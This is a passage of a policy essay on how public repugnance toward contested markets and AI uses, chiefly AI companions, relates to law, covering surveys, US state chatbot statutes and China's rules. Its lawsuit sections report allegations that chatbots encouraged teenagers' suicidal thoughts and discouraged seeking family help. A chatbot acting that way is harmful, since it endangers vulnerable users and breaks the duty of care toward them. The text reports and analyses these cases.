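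Tabarrok's rule that evidence needs reframing therefore looks right for prostitution and too strong for kidneys. Elias and colleagues conclude that people accept a contested market when they see it as the solution to a specific problem. Most people already see the deaths of patients who need a kidney as a problem, so a text only has to show that payment would help those patients. People agree less about what problem prostitution solves. Respondents gave all these answers minutes after reading, and in the later kidney experiment by Elias and colleagues, most never changed theirs.

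An AI company could suffer the same spillover. For instance, publicity about the benefits of sex robots might reduce support for robots that wash the elderly, because both touch people's bodies, though nobody has tested this.

### Experience with AI

Eriksson and colleagues found that people with more experience of a use of AI tended to find it more acceptable, as we would expect if familiarity reduces repugnance. They calculated this correlation for each of their 100 uses. The median was 0.34 for personal uses and 0.21 for uses by organisations, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The uses that people had most experience of also tended to be the most accepted. Eriksson and colleagues suggest a feedback loop, in which acceptable products attract users, whose experience makes the products more acceptable still, while unpopular products face growing barriers.

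But the same figures could arise if nobody changed their mind. Suppose that before anyone in a town of 1,000 has tried getting emotional support from AI, 300 people approve of it and 700 don't. If 40 percent of those who approve and 10 percent of those who don't then try it, there will be 190 users. Even if everyone keeps their original opinion, about 63 percent of users will approve, compared with 22 percent of everyone else, and the correlation between use and approval will be 0.35.

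Other evidence points to at least some selection of this kind. In *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, people's moral objections predicted how little they used AI more than a year later, so the attitude came first. The lower correlation for organisations is also consistent with selection, because customers rarely choose whether a company answers them with a chatbot. That correlation is still above zero, which could be because experience persuades people or because a general liking of AI affects both answers. Experienced people also saw more benefit in a use and found it less risky, dishonest and unnatural, and these perceptions accounted statistically for 44 percent of the link between experience and acceptance. This doesn't show whether experience or acceptance came first either, since people who never found a use unnatural are more likely to try it.

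Repeated surveys show how a population's attitudes change as a technology spreads. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) compares two representative Swiss samples of about 1,500 people each, one from early 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and one from the summer of 2023, after it. Acceptance of AI fell significantly in four of seven decision-making scenarios, and more people wanted human oversight. This is evidence against the idea that exposure to AI automatically makes people more accepting of it, though none of the scenarios concerned companionship and the second sample is now more than three years old.

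The two samples contained different people, so they can't show who changed their mind. A panel survey could, because it questions the same people repeatedly. No published panel survey from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tracked whether people become more accepting of AI companions, griefbots or AI caregivers after using them.

A randomised trial would be better still, because participants don't choose whether they get the product. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people either to chat with Replika or to play games for three weeks, to see whether the chatbot helped or harmed their social lives. In a similar trial, researchers could also ask participants, before and after, whether other adults should be free to use a companion chatbot. They should ask participants' partners and housemates the same question, since a product can please its users for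 years without making anyone else more accepting of it.

### Telling a passing objection from a lasting one

Forecasters can't wait decades to see which objections survive, but they can run a few tests soon after a product appears. The easiest is to ask opponents what they object to. If most of them mention effects that are still unknown, as doctors did with IVF, their opposition could fall quickly once results arrive. If they say that affection or care should never come from a machine, Allen and colleagues' theory predicts a much slower change. Because stated reasons are unreliable, researchers should check them by giving a random half of the opponents good evidence on the point they raised. This should weaken a passing objection, while a lasting one should survive, perhaps with a new reason attached, and may even harden, as women's opposition to organ payments did after the text on prostitution.

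Researchers should also look for any group that moves the other way, since it may be the one that campaigns for a law.

A company can also offer a version without the disputed feature and see whether the same people still object. For an AI companion, it might remove the romance or the monthly fee. If they stop objecting, their objection was to the feature, and the company can address it by redesigning the product, even if the feature never becomes acceptable.

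The most informative test would be to question non-users at launch and again a year later, and compare those who now have a user in the family with those who don't. Exposure isn't randomly assigned, but people rarely choose whether a relative uses the product, so selection should distort this comparison less than one between users and non-users. If a daughter objects as strongly after a year of watching her father talk to his AI companion as she did at the start, unfamiliarity probably wasn't the reason for her objection.

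## From public disapproval to law

Public disapproval may last for years and never lead to a law, and some laws forbid things that most people would allow. Anyone forecasting legal backlash therefore has to predict both what the public will think of a product and whether legislators will act on that opinion.

### Bans without public support

*Popular repugnance contrasts with legal bans on controversial markets* (Roth and Wang, 2020) compares public opinion with law in Germany, Spain, the Philippines and the United States. Roth and Wang recruited about 500 people in each country through online panels and asked them about prostitution, surrogacy and global kidney exchange. In a global kidney exchange, a patient and donor from a poorer country swap kidneys with a pair from a richer one. The richer pair's insurer pays for both operations with the money it saves on dialysis.

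Every respondent read three stories about the same people. James and Erica live in the respondent's own country (or in the United States, for Filipino respondents), and Maria is a married mother in the Philippines. In the surrogacy story, Erica does not want a pregnancy to interrupt her modelling career, so the couple pay Maria a year's average Philippine income to carry their child. Roth and Wang ruled out infertility because some countries make an exception for it. In the prostitution story, James is single and pays Maria the same amount for regular visits. In the kidney story, James and Maria's husband both need transplants, and each wife gives a kidney to the other's husband.

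The table compares the law in each country at the time with the share of respondents who thought the exchange should be legal. The 60 percent figure for surrogacy comes from a summary of the results by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

| Country | Prostitution | Surrogacy | Global kidney exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Legal; majority in favour | Illegal; over 60% in favour | Illegal; about 75% or more in favour |
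| Spain | Legal; evenly split | Illegal; over 60% in favour | Illegal; about 75% or more in favour |
| Philippines | Illegal; minority in favour | Legal; over 60% in favour | Legal; about 75% or more in favour |
| United States | Illegal, except in parts of Nevada; minority in favour | Legal in many states; over 60% in favour | Legal; about 75% or more in favour |

The law matches majority opinion in seven of the twelve cases. In four others, it forbids something that most people would permit. The remaining case, prostitution in Spain, is too close to call.

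Stronger feeling among opponents does not explain these four bans, although a passionate minority can sometimes outweigh a lukewarm majority, as Roth believes happens with payment for American kidney donors. Among Germans, 80 percent of those who wanted global kidney exchange to be legal felt strongly about it, compared with 63 percent of those who wanted it to be illegal. The Spanish figures were 74 and 60 percent. German supporters of surrogacy also felt more strongly than its opponents, while in Spain the two sides did not differ significantly.

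The bans might also be left over from a time when most people supported them. If so, younger respondents should have been more permissive than older ones, but Roth and Wang found no such difference. They acknowledge that opinions could have changed at the same rate in every age group.

Opinion and law are still related. Support for a transaction was 11 to 19 percentage points higher in countries where it was legal, after adjusting for age, income, religion and other characteristics. Either voters influence the law, or people come to accept what the law already permits. If people's views follow the law, an early ban on an AI product might create some of the disapproval that later seems to justify it.

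Roth and Wang suggest looking for an explanation in organised groups with professional or religious interests, which can get their way when most people have no strong view. For example, transplant professionals in Spain and elsewhere opposed global kidney exchange and helped secure European rules against it. A survey of 500 people would barely reflect the views of a few dozen influential doctors, however strongly they held them. Roth has a stake in the dispute, since he helped develop global kidney exchange and has defended it in medical journals. The kidney story also presents the exchange favourably, and Roth and Wang warn that people might vote differently after a referendum campaign.

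They predicted that attempts to lift or get around the bans on surrogacy and kidney exchange would increasingly succeed. But in 2024 Italy, which was not in the survey, made it a crime for Italians to hire a surrogate abroad. Germany's ban has not stopped people from travelling abroad for surrogacy. Erkut and Kübler describe a debate about Jens Spahn, a former health minister who publicly opposed commercial surrogacy and then became a parent through surrogacy abroad. A ban on AI companions would be even easier to evade, because nobody has to travel to use foreign software.

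### Repugnant trades that stay legal

Other transactions are legal despite public disapproval. Carbon emissions trading and the sale of permits to shoot rare animals are both legal in the UK, although Leuker and colleagues' British respondents found the sale of hunting permits highly repugnant. In the study's taboo ratings, hunting rights ranked second and emissions trading 14th, both above the sale of a living person's kidney. Leuker, quoted by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, suggested that lawmakers might reconsider such cases.

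Emissions trading takes place between governments and companies, so most people never see it. Hunting is more surprising, because campaigners have had both public support and an election promise from the winning party. They have been trying to ban imports of hunting trophies, which is narrower than banning the sale of permits. According to a motion before the UK Parliament (2026), 86 percent of more than 44,000 respondents to a government consultation favoured a total ban. People choose to answer consultations, which exaggerates support, but *A handful of unelected peers thwart progress*, by the animal welfare charity Born Free, reports 85 percent support in a poll the charity commissioned in 2022. The Conservatives promised the ban before winning the 2019 election.

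The government then left the job to a backbencher, Henry Smith. His bill passed the House of Commons with support from several parties, but a few members of the House of Lords stopped it. Backbenchers' bills get little parliamentary time, so a handful of opponents can delay one until it expires. In May 2026, MPs were still signing motions in favour of the ban.

### What a law needs besides disapproval

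An identifiable victim helps a bill pass. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation* (2026) links the recent chatbot bills to lawsuits over teenagers who died by suicide or suffered severe distress after long conversations with chatbots. Legislators can name those teenagers, and their parents can testify. A man who gradually stops seeing his friends because he prefers his AI companion is much harder to present to a committee. Kidney patients who die on the waiting list have the same disadvantage. In June 2021, a Democrat and a Republican in Congress proposed trials of non-cash benefits for donors. Most Americans supported that idea in the kidney experiment by Elias and colleagues, but the bill did not pass.

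A law also needs a sponsor, but a single legislator can introduce a bill that nobody else wants. Tennessee's proposed felony for training AI companions is therefore weak evidence of public opinion there. A large number of bills from both parties is stronger evidence. Gluck and Fryc (2026) were tracking 98 chatbot bills in 34 states. Democrats had introduced 53 percent of the bills and Republicans 46 percent, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026). Leuker and colleagues found more repugnance among conservatives, so if repugnance were the main motive, we might expect Republicans to have introduced more of the bills.

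Courts must also accept the reason for the law. The United Nations committee that heard the dwarf-tossing case let France ban a consensual activity to protect human dignity. American courts require a stronger reason when a law restricts private life or speech. In *Lawrence v. Texas* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down a law against gay sex and held that a majority's moral disapproval was not enough to justify it. Ordinary commerce gets less protection, and in 2007 a federal appeals court upheld an Illinois ban on slaughtering horses for human food. The fate of a law restricting AI companions may therefore depend largely on whether judges see using one as private conduct or speech, or as ordinary commerce.

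Protecting children is a safer legal basis for a law than public disapproval. In June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornography sites to check their visitors' ages, although adults have a constitutional right to see the same material. A legislator who thinks nobody should have a romance with a chatbot therefore has a legal reason to propose an age limit instead of a ban. Protective rules may be common partly because they are easier to defend in court.

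Finally, opponents of the law must be weak or divided. Technology companies are rich and well connected, and in August 2025 OpenAI, Meta and Google's parent company were pressing the White House and Congress to block state AI laws, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025). President Trump was sympathetic, but MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026) reports that his administration asked Congress to leave in place state rules protecting children from chatbots. The industry therefore lost an important ally on this issue.

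### Google and the state chatbot bills

Companies that cannot stop a law can still try to shape it. In March 2026, Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared chatbot bills in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska. All six closely resembled a law that Oregon had just passed, but they contained similar changes that favoured the industry:

- Five of the six exempted chatbots that are part of another service, which could let Meta and Google avoid the rules for some popular products.
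- They limited victims' ability to sue. The strictest versions left enforcement entirely to the state attorney general, whose office may not have the staff for it.
- They narrowed the circumstances in which a company must treat a user as a child. Hawaii's bill required "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" that the user was a minor, while some of Arizona's duties applied only to minors with accounts.

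Google supported the bills in Arizona, Hawaii and Nebraska, and its representative suggested changes to the Hawaii text at a hearing on 18 March. The bills' similar wording suggests coordination but does not prove that Google wrote them. Neither Google nor the sponsors answered Transformer's questions. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, said he had seen no model bill, but that Google was "consistent on what they want to see". His group objected to the Hawaii bill's rule on minors, arguing that it could force companies to collect more data about their users.

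The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy campaign group, drafted the *People-First Chatbot Bill* (2026), which would let individuals sue over violations of its privacy, security and disclosure rules. The bill would also require companies to publish safety figures and regularly remind users that a chatbot is not a person.

The two sides disagreed about who could sue, which companies the rules would cover and how much a company had to know about a user's age, not about whether adults should be allowed to have AI companions. A company that owns a larger app has a reason to want the exemption for chatbots inside such apps, but someone who finds affection from a machine repugnant does not. The exemption is therefore better evidence of organised interests than anything the bills' supporters said about children.

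At least three of the six states, Colorado, Idaho and Nebraska, later passed chatbot laws, although Transformer had expected Nebraska's bill to die in committee. The laws may help the industry less than the critics feared. *Chatbot laws coming to a state near you*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, puts all three in the group with the broadest definition of a chatbot. Lobbying seems to have affected the details of these bills much more than the demand for them, which came from the lawsuits and public concern about children.

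### How to code a law

To compare predictions with outcomes, researchers need to record every law in the same way. A simple record needs only five entries: the product, whom the law protects, what it forbids or requires, whether consenting adults may still use the product, and the reason the legislators gave. The table shows these entries for three American laws.

| Entry | National Organ Transplant Act (1984) | Illinois AI therapy law (2025) | New York youth chatbot law (2026) |
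|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Human organs | Therapy provided by AI | Companion features of chatbots |
| Whom it protects | Donors and patients | People seeking therapy | Users under 18 |
| What it forbids | Payment for an organ | AI acting as a therapist | "Unsafe" features for minors |
| May consenting adults still use it? | They may donate or swap organs, but not sell them | No, although they may discuss their problems with a general chatbot | Yes |
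| Stated reason | Body parts should not be commodities | Therapists should be qualified and licensed | Child safety |

The fourth entry distinguishes a ban on adult use from a protective rule, and is the most important for testing predictions about repugnance. Gluck and Fryc sort chatbot provisions into groups such as transparency, regulated services, data protection and liability. Those groups are a good basis for the third entry, but a provision in any of them could either allow or prevent adult use of a product.

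Coding each provision separately is better, since one statute can ban a product for children and require a label for adults. Coders should also read the definitions closely because, as the Future of Privacy Forum points out, a small change in how a bill defines a chatbot can determine whether it covers a tutoring program or a customer service assistant. Coding a bill both as introduced and as passed would show what lobbying changed.

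Failed bills belong in the data too. The public version of Gluck and Fryc's tracker includes only bills that have passed at least one legislative chamber. That suits companies preparing for laws they may soon have to follow, but extreme proposals often die in committee, so a researcher who relied on such a list would miss many attempts to ban adult use.

### When harm is only the stated reason

The reason legislators give for a law is the least reliable entry. The Senate committee that considered the organ act wrote openly that human body parts should not be viewed as commodities. A legislator today who feels the same way about friendship has good reasons to talk about safety instead, because safety arguments appeal to colleagues who do not share the feeling and hold up better in court.

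Many statutes begin with a findings clause listing the facts that the legislature says justify the law. Lawyers often draft these clauses with a future court case in mind, so the clauses tend to emphasise measurable harm. Sponsors speak more freely in debates and interviews, where words such as "unnatural" or "dignity" would suggest repugnance. Even then, the evidence can be ambiguous. Axios' *California AI bill advances as moratorium looms* (2025) describes state senator Steve Padilla's chatbot bill as a response to companies that market chatbots as a remedy for loneliness. Someone could object to that marketing because they think the remedy does not work, or because they think friendship should not be sold.

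A law's prohibitions are usually better evidence of why its supporters object to a product. Padilla's bill, as Axios described it, would have stopped operators from using chatbots to boost engagement. That would fit a worry about dependence, but it would do little for anyone who thought chatbots were wrong in themselves. By contrast, the California horsemeat measure banned even inspected meat, which concern for diners' safety would not explain.

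Researchers can check whether a law is broader than its stated reason requires. If the legislative findings cover only children but the law also bars adults from using the product, or if the sponsor rejects an exemption for products that pass a safety trial, concern about harm probably doesn't fully explain the law. This test can mislead when a broad law is easier to enforce. For example, a legislature might ban a product for everyone because it does not trust age checks.

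### Repugnance without laws, and laws without repugnance

A theory that predicts law from repugnance can predict laws that never pass or miss laws that do. Very few of the roughly 110 occupations that Friis and Riley classed as morally repugnant to automate have a law that keeps AI out. Therapy is the clearest example of one that does. The table compares two of the highest-scoring occupations with two uses of AI that American states began to regulate for other reasons.

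| Use of AI | Is it repugnant? | State laws | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing clergy | Yes, with a score of 5.91 out of 7 | Apparently none | Congregations can refuse, and the constitution limits interference in religion |
| Replacing athletes | Yes, with a score of 5.52 | Apparently none | Sports leagues decide who may compete |
| Setting prices by algorithm | Partly, but mainly feared as unfair | New York, 2025 | Higher bills and possible collusion |
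| Refusing health insurance claims | Mainly feared as unfair and unsafe | Arizona, Maryland and Texas, 2025 | Patients denied care, and pressure from doctors |

The cases of clergy and athletes suggest that strong repugnance does not lead to law when people can easily avoid the product. A parish that wants a human priest can have one, and a football league can exclude robots without a statute. There is also no large company trying to replace either group, so campaigners have no target. The lack of laws could therefore be temporary. If a company began selling AI confession to dioceses that were short of priests, legislators might take an interest, although American courts would probably stop them from deciding who may hear a confession.

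Algorithmic pricing is harder to classify. One New York law requires companies to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. Another forbids landlords from using shared software to coordinate rents. People dislike being charged more than their neighbours, but this is a customer's complaint about a bad deal rather than a third party's objection to someone else's purchase. Few people mind student discounts, which also depend on personal information. Still, unfair prices can provoke reactions that look like repugnance. Leuker and colleagues' respondents rated price gouging after a natural disaster as more taboo than selling a kidney, even though the buyer agrees to pay. New York's disclosure rule would satisfy people who object to secrecy, but not those who think such pricing is wrong even when disclosed.

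The insurance laws fit repugnance least well. Roth's definition requires willing parties, but a patient whose insurer uses software to refuse an operation never wanted the software involved. Doctors also had an interest in the outcome, and the California Medical Association sponsored a similar California law that took effect in January 2025. The clearest evidence is that neither the Arizona nor the Texas law stops software from approving a claim. Arizona's requires a doctor to review a claim before an insurer denies it as medically unnecessary, and the Texas law restricts automated refusals. If legislators had thought it wrong in principle for a machine to judge whether someone needs an operation, they would have objected to automated approvals too.

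## AI companions

AI companions are the subject of more new law than any of the other three products, so they are the fullest test of whether repugnance leads to bans on adult use. Fifteen American states and China now have rules written specifically for chatbots. Public opinion is harder to establish, because most surveys cover whether people have used an AI companion themselves, and few cover whether they think others should be free to use one.

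### Use and disapproval

Estimates of how many young people use AI companions depend heavily on the question. *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human* (Yanes, 2026) cites a survey by Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, in which 72 percent of Americans aged 13 to 17 had used one at least once and 52 percent used one a few times a month or more. *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026), a legislative analysis, reports that roughly half of teenagers use companion chatbots, 24 percent at least weekly and 11 percent daily. The research organisation RAND asked 12- to 21-year-olds whether they had used a chatbot "for advice or help when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed", and 19.2 percent said they had.

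The highest of these figures includes teenagers who tried a digital character once out of curiosity. Only a third of Common Sense Media's respondents had used companions for social purposes, which included role-play and practising conversation. The RAND question is closer to what worries parents, but it also covers ChatGPT and other general chatbots, which most people would not call companions.

The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in 2025 that a third of British adults had used AI for emotional support or social interaction in the previous year, and that about 4 percent did so daily.

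None of this shows what other people think of AI friendship. In a Pew Research Center survey of American adults in June 2025, half expected AI to worsen people's ability to form meaningful relationships, and only 5 percent expected AI to improve it. That is a belief about harm to society, but Pew asked about AI in general and did not ask whether a neighbour should be free to have an AI companion. Eriksson and colleagues did not include an ordinary AI friend among the uses they asked about.

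A better survey would describe one companion and ask whether the law should let an adult use it, then ask the same about a 15-year-old. Legislators have answered those two questions very differently, and the survey would show whether the public does too.

### Deaths, lawsuits and bills

Character.AI lets users talk to invented characters, many of them created by other users. In October 2024, the mother of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida who had died by suicide, sued the company and Google. She alleged that her son had become deeply attached to a character that subtly encouraged his suicidal thoughts (Singer and Sheehan, 2026, *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them*).

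| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | Juliana Peralta, 13, of Colorado, dies by suicide after months of conversations on Character.AI |
| February 2024 | Sewell Setzer III dies |
| October 2024 | Setzer's mother sues Character.AI and Google |
| January 2025 | Senator Steve Padilla introduces Senate Bill (SB) 243 in California |
| April 2025 | Adam Raine, 16, of California, dies by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT |
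| August 2025 | Raine's parents sue OpenAI |
| September 2025 | Peralta's family sues Character.AI |
| October 2025 | California enacts SB 243, and Character.AI announces a ban on users under 18 |
| January 2026 | Character.AI and Google agree to settle the Setzer case and several others |
| September 2026 | California enacts SB 1119, which bears Adam Raine's name |
| October 2026 | New York enacts S9051B |

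The bills followed the lawsuits more closely than the deaths. Peralta's death was the earliest, but her family did not sue until almost two years later, when California's first bill was already well advanced. Replika had been selling companionship since 2017. If people found buying a friend repugnant in those years, that feeling did not produce a law until a grieving mother gave legislators and reporters a specific person to discuss.

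This order fits the harm explanation but does not rule out repugnance, because a scandal can give people who already disliked a product a respectable reason to act. The cases also do not establish how much harm companions cause. With millions of young users, some would die by suicide even if chatbots had no effect, so the conversations are better evidence than the number of deaths. Because the Setzer case was settled, no jury decided whether Character.AI's chatbot had contributed to his death. In the Raine case, the complaint alleges that ChatGPT validated the boy's suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from seeking his family's help, which is stronger evidence of harm than the fact that he used it.

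The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also lists a 23-year-old Texan who died in July 2025 after a four-hour conversation with ChatGPT. The alleged victims therefore include adults, but the laws that followed protect adults much less than they protect children. ChatGPT's role in several of these cases also matters for how a companion is defined. OpenAI sells it as a general assistant, but some users treat it as a confidant, and legislators have increasingly written their definitions to cover both.

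Character.AI announced a ban on minors before any state required one, an example of a company withdrawing its product. The ban applied only to the users at the centre of the lawsuits, so adults kept their characters.

### What the states require

California's SB 243 applies to chatbots "capable of meeting a user's social needs". Their operators must have and publish a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts, including a referral to a crisis service. They must also tell users that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might be misled. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the user every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable steps to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images. Injured users can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

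Governor Gavin Newsom signed that bill but vetoed a stricter one by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. It would have barred companies from offering minors any companion that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or engage in sexual conversation. Newsom promised to work on another bill the following year, and the result was SB 1119.

By then other states had also passed companion laws. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) counts twelve states with such laws by the middle of 2026, although it names only eleven and describes a twelfth, Hawaii, as awaiting its governor's signature. Hawaii's governor then signed, so twelve is right for July. *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) lists sixteen enacted laws, some from 2025, in fifteen states, because it also includes Maine, New Hampshire and Utah. The two major laws of autumn 2026 came from California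 and New York, which were already on both lists.

All the laws that MultiState compares require crisis procedures and reminders that the user is talking to an AI. Connecticut and Rhode Island extend the crisis procedures to threats against other people, and Georgia and Washington extend them to eating disorders. Most of the states also require operators to take reasonable measures to keep sexual content, romance and emotional manipulation away from minors.

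Seven of the eleven states that MultiState names require reminders for adults as well as children, usually every three hours. Some states also apply their content restrictions to everyone, apparently to spare companies from checking ages rather than to stop adults from having AI friends. Adults in those states may still lose features because of rules that legislators wrote with children in mind.

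The reminders would do little for somebody who finds AI friendship repugnant. Research that the California committee quotes suggests that users are often fully aware, when they think about it, that their companion is not a person, and that they value the conversations anyway. These users can read the reminder and keep talking, so reminders mainly help users who are confused.

SB 1119 goes much further for minors. According to *A Victory for Children*, a press release from Senator Steve Padilla's office, companies must assess a companion's risks before releasing it, submit to independent audits, and notify a parent of a credible threat of imminent self-harm. Limits on a child's time and on the chatbot's memory apply by default, and only a parent can change them. Companies are liable if they fail to take reasonable measures against romantic role-play, excessive flattery, and manipulation that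 encourages a child to withdraw from friends and family.

The Senate passed the bill 39–0 and the Assembly 64–4. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*, reports that even OpenAI supported it. Newsom signed it on 10 September along with twelve other bills on children's safety online. The most controversial of them concerns social media rather than AI companions, and requires companies either to remove features such as infinite scroll for users under 16 or to keep those users off their platforms.

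Another of the bills comes closer to banning a companion product outright, with a four-year moratorium on AI chatbot toys for children under 16, according to the local news site DanvilleSanRamon. An adult normally buys such a toy and might be satisfied that it is safe, but the legislature wanted to protect the child who plays with it.

### New York's twelve features

New York's law is the best American evidence that legislators object to simulated friendship itself. The bill, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), lists what a chatbot may not do with a minor. The table's second column gives the concern each prohibition seems to address most directly.

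| What the chatbot may not do | Main concern |
|---|---|
| Promote suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol abuse | Injury |
| Encourage secrecy, isolation or avoidance of professional help | Injury |
| Put engagement ahead of its safety guardrails | Injury |
| Produce sexually explicit material | Sexual harm |
| Suggest that it is human, alive or has human emotions | Deception |
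| Deceive minors about its mechanical nature | Deception |
| Present personal opinions or make emotional appeals | Deception or dependence |
| Flatter the user | Dependence |
| Ask unprompted questions about the user's emotions | Dependence |
| Use personal or health information from an earlier session or more than twelve hours ago | Dependence or privacy |
| State or imply a personal, professional or authority relationship with the user | The relationship |
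| Use any other feature simulating companionship that the attorney general adds by regulation | The relationship |

The first two prohibitions cover most of what the lawsuits allege. The last two go well beyond that, which suggests that legislators were concerned about more than suicide. A chatbot that told a 15-year-old "I'm your friend, and I think you should call your sister" would break the law, even if the advice was good and the girl took it.

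The law also covers more than companion apps. It applies to any generative AI system that holds a continuing conversation in ordinary language, with exceptions for narrow tools such as customer service bots. Read literally, it could stop a general chatbot from playing Abraham Lincoln for a student's history homework, because Lincoln was human, or from telling the student which of two poems it preferred. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that several categories are broadly worded or undefined. Levy reports that Gluck asked where "ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

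The restriction on memory might work against the law's main purpose. If a boy tells a chatbot on Monday that he wants to die, the law bars the chatbot from using that information on Tuesday. This prevents a company from using what he confides to build a relationship with him, but it may also prevent the chatbot from detecting that he is in danger. California lets a parent turn the memory back on, but New York's law has no exception for parental consent.

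Adults may still have all twelve features, but only after the company has used an approved method to establish that they are not minors. The Business Council (2026), a New York employers' group, complained that this requirement, in an earlier version of the bill, "effectively gates all users", and the final text keeps it. A company can therefore break the law if it gives an adult a chatbot that calls itself his friend before checking his age.

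New York has required an age check for simulated friendship, as Texas did for pornography. States usually reserve age checks for things they consider dangerous for children, improper, or both. Governor Kathy Hochul gave both kinds of reason when she signed the bill. She read a letter from a California mother whose son had died by suicide after long use of a chatbot, then promised that minors would no longer have chatbots that pretend to be their "friends, boyfriends and girlfriends", according to LaCasse.

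### Congress

The best-known federal proposal is the GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced in October 2025. It would ban companies from offering AI companions to minors and require chatbot users to prove their age, but companions would remain legal for adults. Congress had not passed it when New York acted a year later.

The three federal chatbot bills that Gluck and Fryc list as having advanced are different ones. The House passed the KIDS Act, which requires reminders every three hours that a chatbot is not human, and Senate committees approved the Youth AI Privacy Act and the CHATBOT Act. Both chambers accept that adults will use chatbots, but they disagree about how strictly to protect children. Several senators called the House's wider package of child safety bills "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids'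 Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

### China's Interim Measures

China's rules apply more directly to adults. On 10 April 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, and four other agencies published the Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services, which took effect on 15 July. The measures cover services that imitate a human personality to provide continuing emotional interaction, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). Customer service, work assistants and educational tools are exempt.

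For users of any age, a provider must not:

- design the service to replace real social interaction, control users' psychology or cause addiction;
- cater excessively to users, induce emotional dependence or damage their real relationships;
- use emotional manipulation to push users into unreasonable decisions;
- obstruct anyone who wants to leave the conversation.

The provider must also display a reminder after every two hours of continuous use. If it detects a threat to a user's life, it must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact, even when the user is an adult.

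Minors are completely banned from using virtual partners and family members. Children under 14 need a guardian's consent to use any other companion service, and all minors must use a special mode with time limits and parental controls. Providers must give elderly users guidance on healthy use and show them safety warnings.

Fines are small, at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), but regulators can order a provider to stop a service. Companies must submit a safety assessment before launching a service and again when it reaches a million registered or 100,000 monthly users, and app stores must check that they have done so. In the United States, companies mostly learn whether a companion is acceptable through lawsuits after launch.

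Singer and Sheehan describe a December 2025 draft of the rules that let a guardian permit a minor's use of emotional companionship services, required a human employee to take over any conversation about self-harm, and required companies to get each user's consent before training models on their conversations. The final Measures require intervention without specifying a human takeover, and require separate consent only for sensitive personal information. Both changes make compliance easier for companies. However, the final rules are stricter on virtual partners and relatives for children, because a guardian can no longer agree to them.

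Harm was an important motive in China too. Singer and Sheehan report that China had seen no comparably famous deaths, but that the Character.AI case often came up in its policy discussions. China also had a model in its existing limits on children's video games.

Xin Yanyan (2026), a researcher at Fudan University, sees a deeper difference between the two countries in *价值嵌入与程序防御*, which compares the Chinese draft with the earlier California and New York laws. In Xin's view, American law treats AI as a neutral tool and lets users decide how intimate to become with it, intervening only in extreme cases such as suicide. Chinese law treats users as vulnerable and tries to protect real social relationships as well as individuals. The contrast still holds for adults, but New York has since made it much weaker for children.

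### A child's safety or a view of friendship

One argument for reading these laws as protection for children and limits on conduct is that adults in California, New York and China can still pay for an AI companion and use it daily. No American state has enacted anything like Tennessee's proposed felony for training a companion. Repugnance should have produced bans on adult use, but so far it has not, despite terrible publicity for the companies involved.

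Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) reports that the Chinese government, in the Measures, urges companies to expand into companionship for the elderly and support for people with special needs. The government therefore probably does not consider affection from a machine wrong in itself.

Much of the American legislation also looks like a continuation of the fight over social media. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) complains that many chatbot bills copy age checks, content restrictions and bans from social media laws. Ambrose, who writes for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, calls for an end to "moral panic", but the copying suggests a milder reaction than panic about artificial friends. California's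 legislature treated companions much as it treated infinite scroll, which few people find repugnant.

The other reading starts from China's ban on designing a service to replace real social interaction. Suppose a widower gives up a weekly card game he never enjoyed and spends the evening with an AI companion. He sleeps better, drinks less and tells his doctor he is happier. A regulator concerned only with his welfare would have no reason to interfere, but one who thinks people ought to have human friends would, and the Measures give that regulator grounds to act if the company designed its product to replace real social interaction.

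The widower's choice also affects his former card partners, which complicates the example. They have lost a fourth player, and if enough people make the same choice, anyone who still wants human company will find less of it. That would be a measurable harm to outsiders, which Roth's definition of repugnance excludes. The California committee quotes a similar argument that artificial intimacy may change social norms in ways that weaken human relationships. Nobody has shown that AI companions have had this effect on a whole society. A legislature that acts before there is such evidence may be cautious, or it may value human friendship regardless of the evidence.

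New York's ban on implying a personal relationship also gives the moral reading some weak support, since a company cannot escape the ban by proving that its chatbot makes teenagers less lonely. The support is weak because legislators may have left out such an exemption to make the law easier to enforce, as with the age limit for alcohol. They could also ban simulated friendship for minors purely as a precaution, since the relationship plausibly contributes to the harm. According to his mother's lawsuit, Setzer's attachment to the character made its words dangerous.

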